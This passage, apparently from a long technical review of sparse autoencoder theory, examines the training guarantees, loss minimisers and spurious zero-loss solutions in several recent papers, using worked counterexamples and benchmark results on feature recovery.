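Keeping ε makes the required width even larger. With ε = 0.1, the theorem's probability of success is 98%, but the limit on p falls and the exponent of 1/p rises, so the required width becomes about 6 × 10¹⁶.

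Removing the unnecessary factor of n reduces the number of units from n³ to n², or 3 × 10⁸. Using the exact Gaussian tail for the probability of a lucky start reduces it to about 10⁸ if every feature is to have a unit with a lucky start, which is still around 6,000 units per feature.

The dependence on s is the more serious problem. At the highest permitted frequency, the printed condition becomes M ≳ n^((s+3)/2). For s = 10 active features and n = 16,384, this is about 2 × 10²⁷ units. The SAEs that Chen and colleagues train on language models have hundreds of active units per input.

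Unequal strengths can lower the exponent. The general version of the theorem replaces s in the exponent by 1/h², where h is the strength that a feature reaches in at least a small share of its data points (one over a power of log n). Because codes have length 1, a feature that reaches strength 1/2 that often needs an exponent of only 4, however many features accompany it. But more varied strengths also lower the upper limit on p.

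Experiments need far smaller widths. The two grids used four units per feature, or about 262,000 units for 65,536 features, while the printed condition requires 3 × 10¹⁴. Other methods also work with narrow networks. On the synthetic benchmark in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, the full-width networks have one unit per feature, and one run scored 0.90 out of 1 on MCC, which measures how well the learned features match the true ones.

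Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the small output scale. In the experiments the scale is 1, and each unit's gradient depends on the residual y − ŷ. Once a unit has learned a feature, the output contains that feature and the residual no longer does. The gradient then stops pushing other units to learn it, so fewer units are wasted. The theorem does not capture this benefit, and Chen and colleagues leave it as an open question.

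This is probably only part of the explanation. Interaction between units prevents duplicates, but the theorem needs its enormous width because it requires a lucky start, not because of duplicates. The experiments also start differently from the theorem, with biases that begin at zero and adjust during training. At first, every unit is therefore active on about half of the data and has no high threshold to overcome.

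Even with a fixed threshold, an ordinary start may be good enough. In the reference case, a typical unit's best cosine with any feature is about 0.12. A rough calculation with the update rule suggests that one very large step, with p = 1/645 and unlimited data, would raise it to about 0.25. Other active features often push the input over the threshold when the best feature alone would not, an effect the proof leaves out. But the unit also moves towards its second- and third-best features, whose cosines started almost as high. Separating them could take many more steps, and the proof covers only a constant number.

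If each unit eventually settled on one feature, independently of the others, three units per feature would find about 95% of the features, and ten per feature would miss about one of the 16,384. The experimental results are much closer to this estimate than to the theorem's width condition.

### The simplifications and their defence

Chen and colleagues defend the assumption of Gaussian features in the appendix. They say it gives them clean bounds on the inner products between features and on the distribution of inputs, and they consider extending the result to other distributions out of scope. As evidence that the result is robust, they point to their synthetic experiments, which draw features uniformly from the unit sphere, and to their results on real language models.

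The first piece of evidence is weak because a Gaussian vector scaled to a fixed length is uniformly distributed on the sphere, so the two kinds of features differ only in length, by about 2% when d = 1,024. Related concepts in real data may have similar directions, which would cause the most trouble, and the experiment does not test this. Gaussian conditioning requires the unused part of the dictionary to be pure noise, so a structured dictionary would break that step. Nobody knows the true features of real language models, so tests on those models cannot measure recovery directly. In the June 2025 version, Chen and colleagues point out that their uniqueness theorem needs only incoherence, and they hope the training theorem can be extended in the same way.

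The proof requires a smooth activation function, which is a smaller concern. Smoothness limits how much errors grow from one step to the next, and ReLU has a corner. Chen and colleagues give softplus, log(1 + e^x), as an example of a suitable function, but it decays too slowly to meet their definition, which requires the function to be smaller than a power of 1/n just below zero. A sharper version, log(1 + e^(kx))/k with k a power of log n, does qualify, and it approaches ReLU as n grows. A refined proof for ReLU itself seems plausible, and they leave it to future work. JumpReLU, which they use for language models, is further from the assumptions because it jumps at its threshold.

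A constant number of steps is enough because, at the required learning rate, one update replaces most of the old weight vector. Each step also uses all the data. Practical training makes many thousands of small updates on batches and changes the biases and output scales. A proof for that setting would need to control the drift β over many more steps.

The assumption that features occur with similar frequencies is perhaps the least realistic one for language. Chen and colleagues argue that the theorem extends to several groups of units with different biases, because units with a tiny output scale don't affect each other. The theorem extends easily to different biases, but its condition on frequencies still compares each feature with the most common feature in the data, whichever group a unit belongs to. A feature a thousand times rarer than the most common one still has a large λ, and the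 bound on β then grows a thousandfold at each step. So the theorem doesn't prove that groups solve the problem of unequal frequencies, although the idea may well work in practice.

### Whether it is the first such result

Chen and colleagues write that, to their best knowledge, they provide "the first dynamical analysis and learning guarantee for SAE training". They do not cite Nguyen and colleagues' 2019 theorem, which is also a dynamical analysis with a learning guarantee for a tied one-layer autoencoder. The random start was new in 2025, as were dictionaries that can have far more features than dimensions.

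| | Nguyen and colleagues (2019) | Chen and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | within order 1/log d of the features | random |
| Units | exactly one per feature | about n³ or more |
| Do units affect each other? | yes | no |
| Number of features | at most a constant times d | any power of d |
| Feature directions | incoherent and well spread | random Gaussian |
| Active features (non-negative codes) | up to order log² d | a constant, at least 3 |
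| Data | unlimited fresh samples | one fixed sample |

Neither theorem is a special case of the other. In the 2019 setting, each unit's gradient depended on the errors of the whole network, and the proof worked only when every unit was already near its own feature. The 2025 proof avoids this difficulty by removing that dependence.

The two results could perhaps be combined. Independent training would bring some units close to each feature, and once the duplicates were discarded, joint training at the full output scale would start close enough for the 2019 theorem to apply. A proof would need the first stage to end at a distance below order 1/log d, but the theorem for that stage gives only 1 − o(1), without a rate. The second stage would have to allow n to be much larger than d. The proof would also need a way to choose one unit per feature without knowing the features, although units that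 have converged to the same feature should be easy to recognise because their weight vectors nearly coincide.

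## Which tied weights minimise the reconstruction loss

The theorem of Chen and colleagues covers units that train separately, whereas an SAE trains on the reconstruction error of the whole network. If other weights had a lower error than the features, longer training could move the network away from the features. In *On the Theoretical Understanding of Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders and Beyond*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied which tied weights minimise this error. The revised version, published at ICLR 2026 as *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, has five theorems.

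### A closed-form answer, and two ways to lose a feature

The network has M tied ReLU units, with no bias and no sparsity penalty. Feature strengths are non-negative and independent, and each feature is absent from a data point with probability S. Theorem 1 states that setting the weights to the transposed dictionary minimises the expected squared error. Each feature then has one unit whose weights equal its dictionary vector, and any spare units have zero weights.

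If this were true at every sparsity, the best network would always have the right weights, and only its codes could be wrong. Cui and colleagues give two numerical examples of wrong codes. In the first, which they call feature shrinking, overlapping features come out too weak, and the strongest unit no longer corresponds to the strongest feature. In the second, feature vanishing, the shrinking is so severe that a feature present in the input disappears from the code.

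Both effects come from negative cross-talk, which lowers a unit's input below the strength of its feature. The dictionary a_1 = (1, 0), a_2 = (0, 1) and a_3 = (0, −1), which Cui and colleagues use in several examples, shows both. The code (0.5, 1, 0.6) produces the data point (0.5, 0.4), and the three units return 0.5, 0.4 and 0. Feature 2 shrinks from 1 to 0.4, feature 3 vanishes, and the unit for feature 1 is now the strongest. Training on reconstruction error could not correct this code, because 0.5 a_1 + 0.4 a_2 already reconstructs the data point perfectly.

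(The first version of the paper illustrates the failure with the code (1, 1, 0) and reports an output of (1, 0, 0). The correct output is (1, 1, 0), so the network recovers this code. The code (1, 1, 1) does fail.)

In the reference case the effect is mild, because two active features typically change each other's strength by only about 3%, up or down.

### Data points with a single feature

In the limit S → 1, data points almost never contain two features. By Theorem 2, the optimal network then recovers the code. By Theorem 3, when M = n, the features are the only weights that minimise the loss, up to order.

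The argument for Theorem 2 starts by sorting data points by the number of features they hold. Empty points cost nothing. Among the others, the share with exactly one feature is

n S^(n−1) (1 − S) / (1 − S^n),

which tends to 1, so to leading order only single-feature points contribute to the loss. If no two features have a positive inner product, the true features give the right code and a perfect reconstruction for such a point, as in the triangle, and no network can have a lower error.

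The limit is far from realistic data. With n = 16,384, allowing only one in a hundred non-empty points to hold two or more features limits the average to 0.02 features per point. At that average, 98% of the points are empty and each feature appears in about one point in 800,000. The non-empty points are also trivial to analyse, since rescaling one to length 1 usually gives a feature.

The condition on inner products restricts the dictionary even more, because at most 2d different unit vectors in d dimensions can have pairwise non-positive inner products. Projecting the other vectors onto the space perpendicular to one vector v keeps their inner products non-positive, since it subtracts (u · v)(w · v), a product of two non-positive numbers, from each u · w. Only −v can project to zero, so each projection removes one dimension and at most two vectors, v and −v. Repeating this for all d dimensions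 gives the bound of 2d.

For ReLU units, the theorems thus cover dictionaries with n up to 2d, while the reference case has n = 16d. The synthetic test in the paper has n = 200 and d = 20, five times the limit, so some pairs of features must have positive inner products. That test also replaces plain ReLU with JumpReLU at a threshold of 0.1 or TopK with K = 2. Cui and colleagues measured how many true features activate each unit on average. The number fell as the data became sparser, as they added units, and when they used a sparse activation function. These trends agree with the theory, but the measure doesn't compare weight vectors with features.

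### A network that copies everything

A pair of ReLU units can pass any number through unchanged:

ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t.

A network with 2d units can use the weight vectors e_1, −e_1, ..., e_d, −e_d, where the e's are the coordinate directions. For each coordinate, one unit of the pair passes the value on and the other outputs zero, so the output equals the input for every vector y, whatever features generated it. Any other orthonormal basis works too, and spare units can have zero weights. Therefore, when M ≥ 2d, the minimum loss is zero, and infinitely many sets of weights unrelated to the features attain it.

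The triangle with four units contradicts Theorem 1. A network with the four weight vectors ±e_1 and ±e_2 copies every point in the plane exactly. The transposed dictionary has one spare unit, and at the point a_1 + a_2 its first two units each return 1/2 instead of 1. Its output is therefore half of the data point, and the squared error is 1/4. The transposed dictionary has a positive loss whenever two features sometimes occur together at similar strengths, while the copying network has none. The limit in Theorem 2 does not show this difference because it discards exactly the points where this happens.

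Three units are too few for the four vectors, but the transposed dictionary still isn't optimal for the triangle. If a tenth of the data points contain two features and the rest contain one, all at strength 1, lengthening all three weight vectors by 1.3% lowers the mean squared error from 0.0250 to 0.0243.

Theorem 1 does hold for some dictionaries. For a_1 = (1, 0), a_2 = (0, 1) and a_3 = (0, −1), the features are themselves part of a copying network, which is why the reconstruction in the shrinking example was perfect.

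In the first version of the paper, Cui and colleagues argue that a sparse activation function is necessary by removing it and finding a linear network that reconstructs the data without recovering the features. Adding ReLU doesn't rule this solution out in a wide network, because two ReLU units with opposite weights can reproduce one linear unit. In the same version, they conclude that recovery doesn't require a sparsity penalty. The copying network shows that a wide ReLU network needs some further restriction, whether a penalty, a bias or a cap on the number of active units.

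Copying doesn't require carefully placed weights either. If the M weight vectors are random Gaussian with variance 2/M per coordinate, the average output is y, and the squared error is about 2d/M of the squared length of y. In the reference case, with M = 16,384 units, that is 12% before any training. Without a threshold, the true features, shortened by the same factor, give about the same loss as these random weights. *Analysis of feature learning in weight-tied autoencoders via the mean field lens* (2021) found that the trained version of this network, a ReLU autoencoder without regularisation, learns the identity map.

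The identity also appears outside the tied setting. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) splits a number into its positive and negative parts in the same way to construct infinitely many TopK networks, with untied encoders, that have zero error on data along a single direction. The appendix to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* relates the paper's theorems to classical dictionary learning and extends them to hierarchies of features, but neither the appendix nor the conference slides discuss copying.

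### Other minima with one unit per feature

Theorem 3 avoids spare units by setting M = n, but this does not guarantee that minimising the loss recovers the features. For example, the features ±e_1 and ±e_2 form the largest dictionary in the plane that the theorem allows. Four units aligned with these features reconstruct every input exactly, and so do four units rotated by 45° from them, so no amount of data can distinguish the two networks by reconstruction error. Yet each rotated unit has a cosine of only 0.71 with its nearest features.

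A second kind of counterexample doesn't involve copying. The reversed triangle, with weights −√2 a_i, already has zero error on single features with M = n = 3. The appendix works out uniqueness only for two orthogonal features in the plane, where the conclusion is correct, and then asserts it for every dictionary. With three orthogonal features e_1, e_2 and e_3 it is false. Consider the weight vectors

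(1, 1, −1)/√2, (1, −1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1, 1)/√2.

On the input e_1, the first two units each output 1/√2 and the third outputs 0. The network returns ½[(1, 1, −1) + (1, −1, 1)] = e_1. It reconstructs the other two features in the same way. Each weight vector is 55° from its nearest features, yet the error is zero on every point that contains a single feature.

These weights have length 1.22. Rescaling every weight vector to length 1 during training, as Nguyen and colleagues do, rules out both this counterexample and the reversed triangle. Using data with two features per point also rules out both. On a_1 + a_2, the reversed triangle returns twice the data point, for a squared error of 1, while the true features return half of it, for a squared error of 1/4. On e_1 + e_2, the orthogonal features are exact, and the three alternative weights have a squared error of 1. Neither change rules out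 the rotated cross, because its weights already have length 1 and it is exact on every input.

### Allowing one active unit

Using TopK with K = 1 fixes both theorems. Only one unit can then be active, so to reconstruct a feature a with zero error, that unit's weights w must satisfy (w · a) w = a. Since the unit's output is positive, w = a. Every network with zero error on single-feature data therefore contains every feature, however many spare units it has. The features must be different, but there is no other condition on their inner products.

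Cui and colleagues also state their results for TopK, but they allow K to be larger than 1. A second unit then also activates whenever its feature has a positive inner product with the active one. In the reference case the second unit's activation is typically about 0.12, so with K = 2 the features no longer reconstruct a single feature exactly.

In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) study SAEs on the embeddings of models that handle both images and text, in which one concept can have a different direction in each modality. Their theory uses K = 1. If there is at least one unit per direction, the directions minimise the loss to leading order as S → 1. They prove separately that with fewer units, the minimiser divides the directions into M groups and represents each group by the single best vector, which is the top eigenvector of a weighted sum of the matrices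 a_i a_iᵀ.

For two equally common features with a positive inner product ρ, that vector is their average, rescaled to length 1. It has a cosine of √((1 + ρ)/2) with each feature and leaves a squared error of (1 − ρ)/2 per feature at strength 1. In the reference case with one unit too few, the closest pair (ρ = 0.19) would merge into a vector with a cosine of 0.77 to both, and neither feature would count as recovered. The merger would leave a total squared error of 0.81, less than the 1 left by ignoring one feature. In synthetic tests by Lee and colleagues, a shared SAE merged pairs of directions that were close but not identical. Those networks had K above 1, biases, and separate encoder and decoder weights, so they were less restricted than the ones in the theorem.

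These results apply to data with one feature per point. When a point has three features of equal strength, a single unit aligned with one of them accounts for only a third of the squared length of y.

### The price of each active unit

With a negative bias, the reconstruction loss distinguishes the copying network from the features even when many features are active. In the 2017 and 2019 proofs, the bias only keeps the units for absent features inactive. In the loss, it also penalises each active unit.

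Suppose every unit has a weight vector of length 1 and a threshold ε, the active units' vectors are orthogonal, and y lies in their span. Each active unit returns its input minus ε, so the output is y minus ε times the sum of the active vectors. With k active units, the squared error is kε². *Zero-bias autoencoders and the benefits of co-adapting features* (2014) gives the general form of this calculation, in which training with a fixed nonzero bias minimises the distance between a data point and a shifted projection of it.

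In the example with the features ±e_1 and ±e_2, each data point with one feature activates one unit of the true dictionary and two units of the rotated cross. When the feature has strength 1 and ε = 0.1, the error is 0.01 for the true dictionary and 0.02 for the rotated cross, which breaks the tie in favour of the true dictionary.

The reference case has a much larger gap, with three features per point and 1,024 coordinates. A typical coordinate of y has size 0.05. Once ε exceeds that, most of the copying units output zero, and their part of y is missing from the reconstruction. The table gives the squared error of both networks as a share of the squared length of y. The figures treat the cross-talk as Gaussian, and all weight vectors have length 1.

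| Threshold ε | True features | Copying network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,200% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 920% | 47% |
| 0.10 | 32% | 89% |
| 0.15 | 2% | 99% |
| 0.25 | 6% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 100% |

Weights that copy the input give a lower reconstruction loss than weights equal to the features when ε is below about 0.09, because with the feature weights thousands of units for absent features still respond. Above 0.09 the feature weights give the lower loss, by a factor of more than 40 at ε = 0.15. Beyond that point their loss grows as ε² because of the error from the three active units.

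An L1 penalty without a threshold doesn't have this effect. At ε = 0 the outputs sum to about 44 per data point for the copying network and about 360 for the true features, since half of the 16,384 units are active, so the penalty also favours copying. Limiting the number of active units does work. With K = 3 the true features give an error of about 0.2%, while the copying network can keep only its three largest coordinates and has an error of about 97%.

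The threshold helps only if training can't remove it. If the biases are free and nothing else encourages sparsity, training can set the copying network's biases to zero and reach zero error, so the true features don't minimise the loss. Untied weights also let training avoid the threshold, because a large encoder and a small decoder make its effect negligible. The table doesn't prove that the true features are the best weights at ε = 0.15, because it compares only two candidates. In the one-feature calculation with a fixed threshold, for instance, slightly longer weight vectors gave a lower loss than the features.

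### Weighting the reconstruction error

Having concluded that ordinary SAEs recover codes only for extremely sparse data, Cui and colleagues propose a modified loss. They begin by asking how the reconstruction error differs from the error in the code, which is what matters for interpretation. Let z be the network's code and r = x − z the error in it. If the weights equal the features, the reconstruction error is

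‖Ar‖² = ‖r‖² + rᵀ(AᵀA − I) r.

The last term is the gap between the reconstruction error and the code error. The reconstruction error can be much smaller. In the triangle with all three features present at strength 1, the data point and the code are both zero, so the reconstruction error is 0 while the code error is 3. Theorem 4 gives the same decomposition for arbitrary weights, with two more terms that vanish when the weights equal the features.

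To remedy this, they minimise ‖Γ(y − ŷ)‖², where Γ is a diagonal matrix with one weight for each coordinate of the data. By Theorem 5 the gap then contains AᵀΓ²A − I, and they choose Γ to bring this matrix closer to zero. Coordinates that mix several features get smaller weights than coordinates that respond to only one. With a_1 = (1, 0), a_2 = (0, 1) and a_3 = (0, −1), the second coordinate mixes two features, so it should get a smaller weight than the first. Lowering its weight from 1 to 0.71, while the first stays at 1, reduces the sum of the squared entries of AᵀΓ²A − I from 2 to 1.

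A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better features. In this example the true dictionary has zero error, so it minimises the loss for every choice of weights. So does any network that copies its input, since Γ times zero is zero. Reweighting can only change the outcome where the network can't reconstruct the data perfectly.

The gap can also shrink without any change to training. AᵀΓ²A has rank at most d, so the sum of the squared entries of AᵀΓ²A − I is at least n − d, which is 15,360 in the reference case. With all weights equal to 1, the sum is about 262,000. Multiplying the whole loss by 1/17 lowers the sum to about 15,420, close to the lower bound, without changing the minimisers. The appendix suggests choosing a triangular Γ that minimises this kind of distance. For random features, that would lower the sum by less than 1% compared with the constant factor.

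The experiments are more encouraging than the argument. Cui and colleagues trained TopK networks with K = 32 on all 12 layers of the language model Pythia-160M, with 32 times as many units as input dimensions. They weighted each coordinate by its variance raised to a power α, because earlier work had linked high variance to coordinates that respond to one concept. They then scored the units by automatic interpretation, in which one language model summarises the texts that activate a unit most and another uses the summary to predict which other texts will activate it.

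With α = 1, the score rose in every layer, by 0.8 to 6.9 points and by 3.8 on average, from baselines of 72 to 80%. With α = 0.5, the average gain was 1.4 points, and the score fell slightly in two layers. The score also rose by 1.9 to 2.7 points in the last three layers under a faster variant of TopK. On image features from a ResNet-18 network, weighting raised the share of a unit's top images that belong to the same class. On synthetic data, it left the reconstruction error about the same.

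Copying is unlikely to explain the baseline in these runs, because it needs one active unit per coordinate and K = 32 allows too few. The recovery theorems don't explain the gain either, because they assume that data points almost never contain two features, whereas these networks use 32 units per input.

The scores are weak evidence of recovery. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that, in many settings, SAEs trained on randomly initialised Pythia models score about as well as SAEs trained on the real ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs with random components are competitive with fully trained SAEs on four standard measures. If a network can score well without having learned the features, a gain of 3.8 points can't establish that the weights moved closer to those features. Measuring the cosine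 between each feature and its closest unit on synthetic data would test this directly.

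## Untied weights and the many solutions with zero loss

The theorems on minimisers assume tied weights, but most SAEs for language models train the encoder and decoder as separate matrices. Tang, Saini and colleagues analyse this untied case in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (December 2025, revised May 2026). They treat SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders as the same problem. A transcoder predicts the output of one component of a language model from that component's input, and a crosscoder reconstructs the activations of several layers from one shared code.

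In all three, the network receives y = Ax and should produce a target Tx, which has the same code x but its own directions t_1, ..., t_n, also of length 1. For an SAE, T = A. Unit m has an encoder vector w_m and a decoder vector u_m, and there are no biases. The activation function must either pass its input unchanged or output zero, as ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK do. The theory doesn't cover ReLU units with a negative bias, because the bias shrinks their nonzero outputs.

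### A sum over single features

Suppose each feature is absent with probability S, independently of the others. Like Cui and colleagues, Tang and colleagues keep only the data points with exactly one feature. The loss becomes

L̃ = Σ_i q_i ‖t_i − ŷ(a_i)‖²,

where ŷ(a_i) is the network's output on the feature a_i, and q_i is the probability that feature i occurs alone times its mean squared strength. The strength factors out because the output of a ReLU or TopK network scales with its input. For JumpReLU it doesn't, since the threshold stays put when the strength changes, so there the formula holds only if all strengths are 1.

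By Theorem 3.1, L̃ differs from the true loss by at most n²·C·(1−S)², where C is the largest squared error on any data point. If every feature is present with probability exactly 1−S, then n(1−S) is the average number of active features, and the bound is C times the square of that average. The difference also can't exceed C times the share of data points with two or more features (last column).

| Average active features | Bound of Theorem 3.1 | Points with two or more features |
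|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 C | 0.5% |
| 1 | C | 26% |
| 3 | 9 C | 80% |
| 10 | 100 C | 99.95% |

The theorem allows an average of up to 1 active feature per point, but at 1 it gives only the already known bound that the loss is at most C. It becomes informative when the average is far below 1.

In the reference case, the bound is 9C and every point has exactly three features, so each q_i is zero and L̃ is zero for every network. If points instead had three features on average, those with one feature would make up 15% of the data and about 5% of its total squared length.

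### Convex in one matrix at a time

Theorem 3.2 fixes the activation pattern, meaning the set of features that activate each unit when they occur alone. While the pattern stays the same, unit m's response to a_i is either zero or w_m · a_i. The output on a_i is then a sum of terms (w_m · a_i) u_m, which is linear in the encoder and decoder separately. The squared error of a linear function is convex, so L̃ is biconvex, meaning it is convex in each matrix with the other fixed.

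L̃ isn't convex in both matrices together. For example, with one unit in one dimension, the loss (1 − uw)² is zero at u = 2, w = 1/2 and also at u = 1/2, w = 2. Halfway between them, at u = w = 1.25, the loss is about 0.32.

This part of the theory doesn't depend on the single-feature approximation. Rister and Rubin (2016), in *Piecewise convexity of artificial neural networks*, had already proved a more general version for any training data and any number of layers, provided the activation functions are continuous. Theorem 3.2 adds coverage of TopK and JumpReLU, which are discontinuous.

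### The loss at the true features

Theorem 3.3 sets the encoder to the features a_i and the decoder to the targets t_i, with zeros for the spare units. The error on a_i again comes from the other units whose features have a positive inner product with it. Each adds an error of length at most μ, and there are fewer than n of them, so the loss satisfies

L̃ ≤ n²·μ²·Σ_i q_i.

The sum Σ q_i is the loss of a network that always outputs zero, so the bound is informative only if nμ is below 1. In the reference case, n²μ² is about 9.7 million, and the actual loss is about 72 times that of the zero network.

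*Paper Walkthroughs*, the lead author's summary, describes this loss as vanishing when the interference between features decreases. For a fixed n and d, the interference can't decrease enough for that to happen. By the Welch bound, nμ is above 1 for every overcomplete dictionary, and in the reference dimensions n²μ² is never below about 246,000. Tang and colleagues, however, define μ with signs, so negative inner products don't count as interference. Their definition accommodates dictionaries like the triangle, where the loss is exactly zero.

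The proof contains a sharper bound that replaces n with the number of wrongly active units, which is at most K − 1 for TopK. In the reference case with K = 3, the loss is at most (2 × 0.19)², or 14% of the zero network's loss, and typically closer to 3%. With K = 1, the loss is zero. So the claim that the true features nearly minimise the loss holds for TopK with a small K. It fails for plain ReLU in the reference case, although Tang and colleagues call this configuration a global minimum.

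### Zero loss with no feature recovered

By Theorem 3.4, L̃ is zero exactly when ŷ(a_i) = t_i for every feature. This follows directly because L̃ is a sum of squares with positive weights. The condition restricts only the outputs, and many pairs of matrices produce the same outputs.

Take an SAE with two orthogonal features, a_1 = (1, 0) and a_2 = (0, 1), and two ReLU units:

- encoder vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2)
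- decoder vectors (2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2)/3

For input a_1, the units output 2 and 1, and the network returns 2·(2, −1)/3 + 1·(−1, 2)/3 = (1, 0). It also reconstructs a_2 exactly. Every weight vector has a cosine of 0.89 with its nearest feature, below the usual cut-off of 0.95. The encoder vectors lean towards each other and the decoder vectors lean apart by the same angle, so the errors cancel.

This network's loss would stay at zero on denser data. When all strengths are non-negative, both units always receive non-negative inputs, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and the reconstruction is exact for every code. Any other invertible encoder with non-negative entries works too, with its inverse as the decoder. Tied weights would rule out all of these except permutations of the features, because the encoder's transpose would have to be its inverse, and permutation matrices are the only non-negative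 matrices with that property. In networks with 2d or more units, untying the weights also allows copying solutions built from any basis, not just an orthonormal one.

A sparsity constraint helps, because the true features have a lower L1 penalty. With the decoder vectors rescaled to length 1, the two units' outputs on a_1 sum to 2.24, compared with 1 for the true features.

TopK with K = 1 forces tied weights to equal the features, but with untied weights it fixes only the decoder. The unit that responds to a_i must have a decoder vector parallel to t_i, while the encoder can vary. For example, the encoder vectors (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with the true features as the decoder, also give zero loss on single features, although each encoder vector is 45° from its feature. On a_1 + a_2, both units output zero, so the reconstruction is zero.

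Tang and colleagues show a trained example with four features in which the loss is close to zero even though the encoder directions miss the features, because the decoder is rotated to compensate. *Paper Walkthroughs* explains that such a run has reached a different global minimum, not a bad local one. More optimisation wouldn't help as long as reconstruction is the only goal. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu reports a consistent result for SAEs trained on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. The loss settled within 20 epochs, but the dictionaries from different random seeds kept growing more alike for more than 1,000.

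### One unit for two features

Training can also stall at a positive loss. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with the same two orthogonal features, q_1 = q_2 = 1, and two units under ReLU followed by TopK with K = 1. Unit 1 has encoder vector (1, 1) and decoder vector (1/2, 1/2). Unit 2 has zero weights and is dead, meaning no data point activates it.

Unit 1 responds to either feature with 1, so the network returns (1/2, 1/2) for both. The residual is (1/2, −1/2) on a_1 and (−1/2, 1/2) on a_2. Each has squared length 1/2, so the total loss is 1. The loss is 2 for the zero network and 0 for the true features.

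The gradient with respect to unit 1's decoder vector is zero here because the two residuals sum to zero. The gradient with respect to its encoder vector is also zero, because each residual is perpendicular to the decoder vector. By convexity, the decoder is therefore optimal given the encoder, and the encoder is optimal given the decoder within the current activation pattern. Such a point is called a partial minimum. *Biconvex sets and optimization with biconvex functions* (Gorski, Pfeuffer and Klamroth, 2007) surveys the general theory.

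A partial minimum need not be a local minimum, because changing both matrices at once may still lower the loss. *Expanded Alternating Optimization of Nonconvex Functions with Applications to Matrix Factorization* (2014) gives the example (x − y)² − x²y². At the origin, changing only x or only y cannot lower this function, but along the line x = y it equals −x⁴, so the origin is a saddle point. According to *Disciplined Biconvex Programming* (2025), stationary points and partial minima are the same for differentiable biconvex problems, and little more holds in general.

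Whether the two-feature example is a trap depends on details that the theorem ignores:

- Under plain ReLU it is a saddle. Give unit 2 the encoder and decoder vectors (t, −t) for a small t. It then responds only to a_1, and the loss becomes 1 − 2t² + 2t⁴. Changing either vector alone would have changed nothing.
- Under K = 1 it is a local minimum, but a flat one. Unit 2's small response always loses to unit 1's, so it stays inactive. However, unit 1 can rotate towards a_1 without any change in the loss, and when it gets there, unit 2 is free to pick up a_2.
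- Under plain ReLU with unit 2's encoder vector set to (−1, −1), it is a flat local minimum with no such exit. Unit 2 is then inactive on both features by a wide margin, and rotating unit 1 doesn't bring it back.

The last case matches experience with dead units, which receive no gradient. A common remedy is to resample them, giving them new weights that point towards poorly reconstructed data. Tang and colleagues tested this on activations from layer 12 of the language model Llama 3.1 8B, with 131,072 units and 30,000 training steps. Resampling after 5,000 steps led to a lower final loss. This supports resampling, but making use of dead units should lower the loss whether or not the network was at a partial minimum.

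### How common spurious minima are

Theorem 3.6 is much more general than the example. According to the theorem, a partial minimum with positive loss exists for every activation pattern that some encoder can produce, provided that every feature activates exactly one unit and at least one unit responds to several features.

The proof has a gap in the step meant to show that the encoder's gradient is zero when the encoder has the right pattern and the decoder is the best one for it. That gradient is a weighted sum of the feature vectors, but the proof replaces each vector a_i with the number w · a_i. This shows only that the gradient has no component along w, so changing the encoder vector's length doesn't help, though changing its direction might.

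The two-feature example shows the failure when the weights are unequal, as with q_1 = 1 and q_2 = 1/2. If the encoder vector stays at (1, 1), the best decoder vector becomes (2/3, 1/3) and the encoder's gradient is (−2/9, 2/9). This gradient is perpendicular to (1, 1), as the proof requires, but it isn't zero, so gradient descent turns unit 1 towards the more common feature until it stops responding to the other. No choice of weights gives a partial minimum in which unit 1 responds to both features.

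Setting both gradients to zero gives the correct condition for an SAE. The decoder vector of a shared unit must be an eigenvector of Σ q_i a_i a_iᵀ, summed over the features that the unit represents, and must have a positive inner product with each of them. Orthogonal features with different weights q_i have no such eigenvector. If the features all have positive inner products with one another, the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that one exists. It is the same merged direction that Lee and colleagues found for networks with too few units.

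The claim about "every pattern" is therefore wrong, but shared units are still possible. In a random dictionary, about half of all pairs of features have a positive inner product, and each such pair satisfies the condition. Tang and colleagues say they don't prove convergence, so their results don't establish how often gradient descent ends at one of these points. They also use activation patterns to explain why one unit may take over a special case of a broader concept, which belongs with the results on nested features.

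### The Linear Representation Bench

To measure recovery directly, Tang and colleagues built the Linear Representation Bench, a synthetic dataset with known features. It has 100,000 data points and 1,000 features in 768 dimensions. They start from random feature directions and push them apart until no two have an inner product above 0.1. Each feature is active with probability 1%, so a data point has ten active features on average. An active feature's strength is a fixed minimum plus an exponentially distributed amount.

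The bench is meant to match the theory's assumptions. It matches the linear ones, but it is far from the sparsity that Theorem 3.1 needs. The theorem's bound is 100C, and C is infinite for any ReLU or TopK network that isn't exact on all the data, because exponential strengths have no upper limit.

The networks have 16,000 units. The score counts a feature as recovered if the absolute cosine between it and some unit's encoder vector is above 0.95. Using the encoder is questionable because it is the part that stays undetermined even when K = 1.

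### Feature anchoring

Anchoring adds a penalty that pulls the first k units towards k known features, in both the encoder and the decoder. The table shows the results with k = 100, scored only on the other 900 features. BatchTopK applies the limit on active units to a whole batch instead of to each data point. Matryoshka SAEs sum the reconstruction errors for several values of K.

| Network | Recovered, no anchors | Recovered, anchors | Mean best cosine, before and after |
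|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 84.9% | 87.6% | 0.983, 0.986 |
| BatchTopK | 84.8% | 89.4% | 0.981, 0.988 |
| Matryoshka | 83.7% | 87.3% | 0.982, 0.985 |
| Crosscoder | 56.4% | 57.7% | 0.940, 0.941 |
| Transcoder | 23.6% | 25.1% | 0.838, 0.838 |
| JumpReLU | 0% | 0% | 0.237, 0.333 |
| ReLU | 0% | 0% | 0.205, 0.246 |

Supplying 100 features led the three TopK variants to find about 25 to 41 more. The ReLU network learned hardly any directions, since 16,000 random vectors would already reach a mean best cosine of about 0.15.

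Choosing K well improved recovery more than anchoring did. With K = 128, the TopK network recovered 86.7% of the features without anchors and 88.0% with them. With K = 32, it recovered every feature with or without anchors.

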